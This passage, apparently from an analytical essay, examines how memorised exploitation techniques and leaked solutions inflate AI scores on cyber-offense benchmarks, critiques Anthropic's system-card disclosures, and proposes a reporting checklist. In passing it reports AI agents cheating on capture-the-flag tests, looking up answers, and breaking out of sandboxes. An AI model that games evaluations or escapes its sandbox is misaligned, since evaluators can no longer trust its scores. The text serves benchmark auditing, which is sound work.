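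Technique recall raises the scores on all four programs. An agent that knows what how2heap teaches about use-after-free bugs can apply it to *notekeeper*, the altered *notekeeper*, the private twin and the altered twin, so the subtraction removes the benefit. If the alteration defeats the technique, the agent loses that benefit in both groups, and the loss cancels too. Some technique recall can still get into the estimate if the alteration breaks a technique that the exposed programs depend on and the fresh ones don't. This is another reason to match the groups.

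So an agent with an estimate of zero could still have solved every program with a method from how2heap, without constructing anything new. I don't know of a similar subtraction for technique recall. Comparing fresh programs on which published methods work with fresh programs on which they fail wouldn't isolate it, because the second group is harder for everybody, and we can't measure how much harder without a group of programs that is free of technique recall, which doesn't exist. The best available evidence is the score on the second group, with an expert checking how the agent solved each program.

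An evaluator who only wants to forecast results on unfamiliar software may not need the four-cell test, because the agent's 30% solve rate on the fresh originals is the best forecast for similar programs. The subtraction shows how far to distrust a score on public challenges, so it is mainly useful to people who want to keep using those challenges. They would have to repeat it for each model, because recall may not inflate every model's score equally. *CTFusion*'s models kept their ranking on live challenges, but the ranking changed in the CTF-ABACUS audit.

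### What developers disclose about exposure

Anthropic has published several system cards in 2026. Their cyber sections describe the tests in detail but contain little about exposure. Kouremetis and colleagues criticise the Claude Opus 4.6 card for calling Cybench "saturated" and reporting near-perfect results without an audit for cheating. Anthropic did write "we consider this evaluation to be saturated", after the model succeeded in 93% of attempts on average, up from 79% for Opus 4.5, and solved every challenge it was given at least once in 30 tries. Anthropic left out three of the 40 challenges because of technical and time constraints. The cyber section reports no audit and doesn't mention whether the agent could reach the internet.

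"Saturated" means only that scores are near the ceiling and can no longer separate strong models. Models could reach that ceiling through skill, memory or looking up the answers. In the Dreadnode study, which included Opus 4.6, more than a third of the flags captured without an instruction about cheating came from runs that involved cheating. Anthropic's agent had different tools, so that share doesn't carry over to its 93%, but it is a reason to audit that number.

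Anthropic also commissioned challenges from expert partners, which it wanted to be much harder than public ones. That is good practice, but the card folds the Cybench results into the totals for each category, so a reader can't tell how many of the solved binary exploitation challenges were public. The card describes nine challenges in that category and then reports 5 solved out of 7, without explaining the other two. It also counts a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds. Under that rule, an agent with a 5% chance per attempt solves a challenge about 79% of the time, because

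$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

Giving full credit if any of 30 attempts succeeds makes sense for measuring misuse risk, since an attacker can also try 30 times. It's unhelpful for estimating recall, because a model that remembers the right steps once in 20 attempts will usually get full credit.

In the May card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) listed ExploitBench, CyberGym, Firefox and OSS-Fuzz but gave Cybench no heading of its own. By September, Anthropic had also retired CyberGym in the Mythos 5.1 card, again because of saturation. CyberGym asks agents to reproduce known bugs in open-source software. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* counts 1,507 of these bugs and lists a best score of 17.9%, from the 2025 paper that introduced the benchmark. Models improved a great deal in the meantime, but the bugs and the benchmark also spent a year online. Retiring the benchmark leaves open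 how much of the rise in scores came from better models and how much from that exposure.

Its replacements aren't obviously less exposed to recall. The Mythos 5.1 card gives June 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff. ExploitBench uses V8 bugs from after 2023, which Anthropic calls recent, and Lee and Brumley published the benchmark in May 2026, so both the bugs and the paper about them could be in the training data. Mythos 5.1 achieved full code execution in 222 of 410 runs. The grader can't rule out that the model remembered some of the steps, and the card's section on these evaluations doesn't compare older and newer bugs.

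Of the tests in the card, Anthropic's own OSS-Fuzz test, which covers 228 open-source projects, comes closest to using fresh targets. The agent gets a starting point in a fully patched program and no clue about any bug. Mythos 5.1 took control of the program on 17 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on four. But Anthropic chose roughly 830 starting points "with known crashing inputs", and the description doesn't make clear how those crashes relate to the bugs the agent was supposed to find.

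For ExploitGym, the card mentions new flags for each run and counts 869 bugs, while Wang and colleagues' paper counts 898. The card also discloses that the same model made the attempt and judged whether it had used the intended bug. This may be harmless, but a second judge or human review of a sample would settle the question.

Exposure matters for Anthropic's own risk categories. Its framework puts a model in Tier 1 if it can help with attacks that use known techniques, and in Tier 2 if it can run operations alone and develop novel offensive capabilities. This distinction is close to the one between technique recall and construction. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and wrote that it had yet to see novel offensive capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also reports no sign of it, although that model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the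 card. These judgements may well be correct, but ExploitBench and ExploitGym start from known bugs, so a high score on either can't show whether a model belongs in Tier 1 or Tier 2.

Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it didn't specifically train the model for cyber work. This makes it less likely that post-training included heap challenges, but pre-training may have. The appendix to the Opus 4.6 card lists more than two dozen URL patterns that Anthropic blocked while the model took Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic knowledge, including sites that host the questions and papers that discuss them. The cyber section has no such list, but compiling one for CTFtime, writeup blogs and copies of the benchmark would take perhaps an afternoon.

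Press reports of scores give even less context. According to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, against 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Comparing those figures with Anthropic's would require knowing the number of bugs, the time limit, the defences and who judged the runs. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the newest Anthropic result, in which Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. A published vulnerability is an exposed target unless it became public after the model's release. Some of the 8-point gain could come from the newer model having been trained on more advisories. Separate scores for bugs published before and after each model's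 cutoff would help show how much.

### What governments disclose

Government testers have published more about cheating than about recall. AISI's rates of attempted cheating and CAISI's audit of its Cybench logs both describe what agents did during a test. The Opus 4.6 card reports that CAISI tested that model for a week, ran it on hundreds of challenges and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in open and closed software. Those discoveries are evidence from fresh targets, but the card gives no scores or count. It reports that the work used tens of millions of tokens. If that is the total for the week, it is about as many as one of Heelan's agents used on a single hard QuickJS exploit, so failing any one challenge would be weak evidence that the model can't solve it.

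Secret tests may become more common. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reported that US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. The article also quotes a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, who said his agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks and that his team considered those tests "useless". A classified heap challenge should stay fresh much longer than a public one. The public would have to trust its results, but an agency could publish the number of targets, their age and the scores on their original and altered forms without revealing the programs.

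### What a report should state

Most of what a reader needs fits on one page. The right-hand column shows how to interpret a score cautiously when the item is missing.

| Item | If the report omits it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, release date and date of the test | Assume the model could have trained on anything public by the day of the test |
| Number of targets with a public solution before the release, with separate scores for those and the rest | Treat the score as a result on exposed targets, and don't use it to forecast results on unfamiliar software |
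| Old or new flags | Allow for recited flags, especially on old and easy puzzles |
| Scores on original and altered forms, and proof that someone solved the altered ones | Treat the share due to recall as unknown, which is different from zero |
| The agent's web access, and what a review of the run records found | Assume that some flags came from look-up |
| Allocator, glibc version and defences, and whether published methods work against them | Assume technique recall, and don't extend the result to newer versions |
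| Number of targets, attempts per target and how attempts become a score | Ignore all but large differences between models |
| Targets that the evaluator dropped or couldn't run | Recalculate the score twice, counting them all as failures and then all as successes |
| Limits on time and spending, and why failed runs failed | Don't read a low score as inability |
| Who checked which bug the agent used | Treat the score as flags captured by any route |

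Unlike outsiders, developers hold the training data, so they could search it for the exact flags and for distinctive lines from the writeups, and report the results. A match would show, without any statistics, that the model was exposed to that target in training. Finding no match wouldn't rule out paraphrases or translations.

Opus 4.6's score of 5 out of 7 in binary exploitation is an example of how to use the table. If the two unexplained challenges were failures, the score would be 5 of 9, or 56%, and if they were successes it would be 78%. With only seven targets, the approximate 95% interval around 5 of 7 runs from 36% to 92%. The test allowed 30 attempts per challenge, mixed public and private challenges in unknown proportions, and didn't separate heap bugs from stack bugs. Someone estimating misuse risk can conclude that Opus 4.6, given enough tries, could solve some fairly standard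 binary exploitation puzzles in early 2026. Finding out how it would do against an unfamiliar heap requires a different test.
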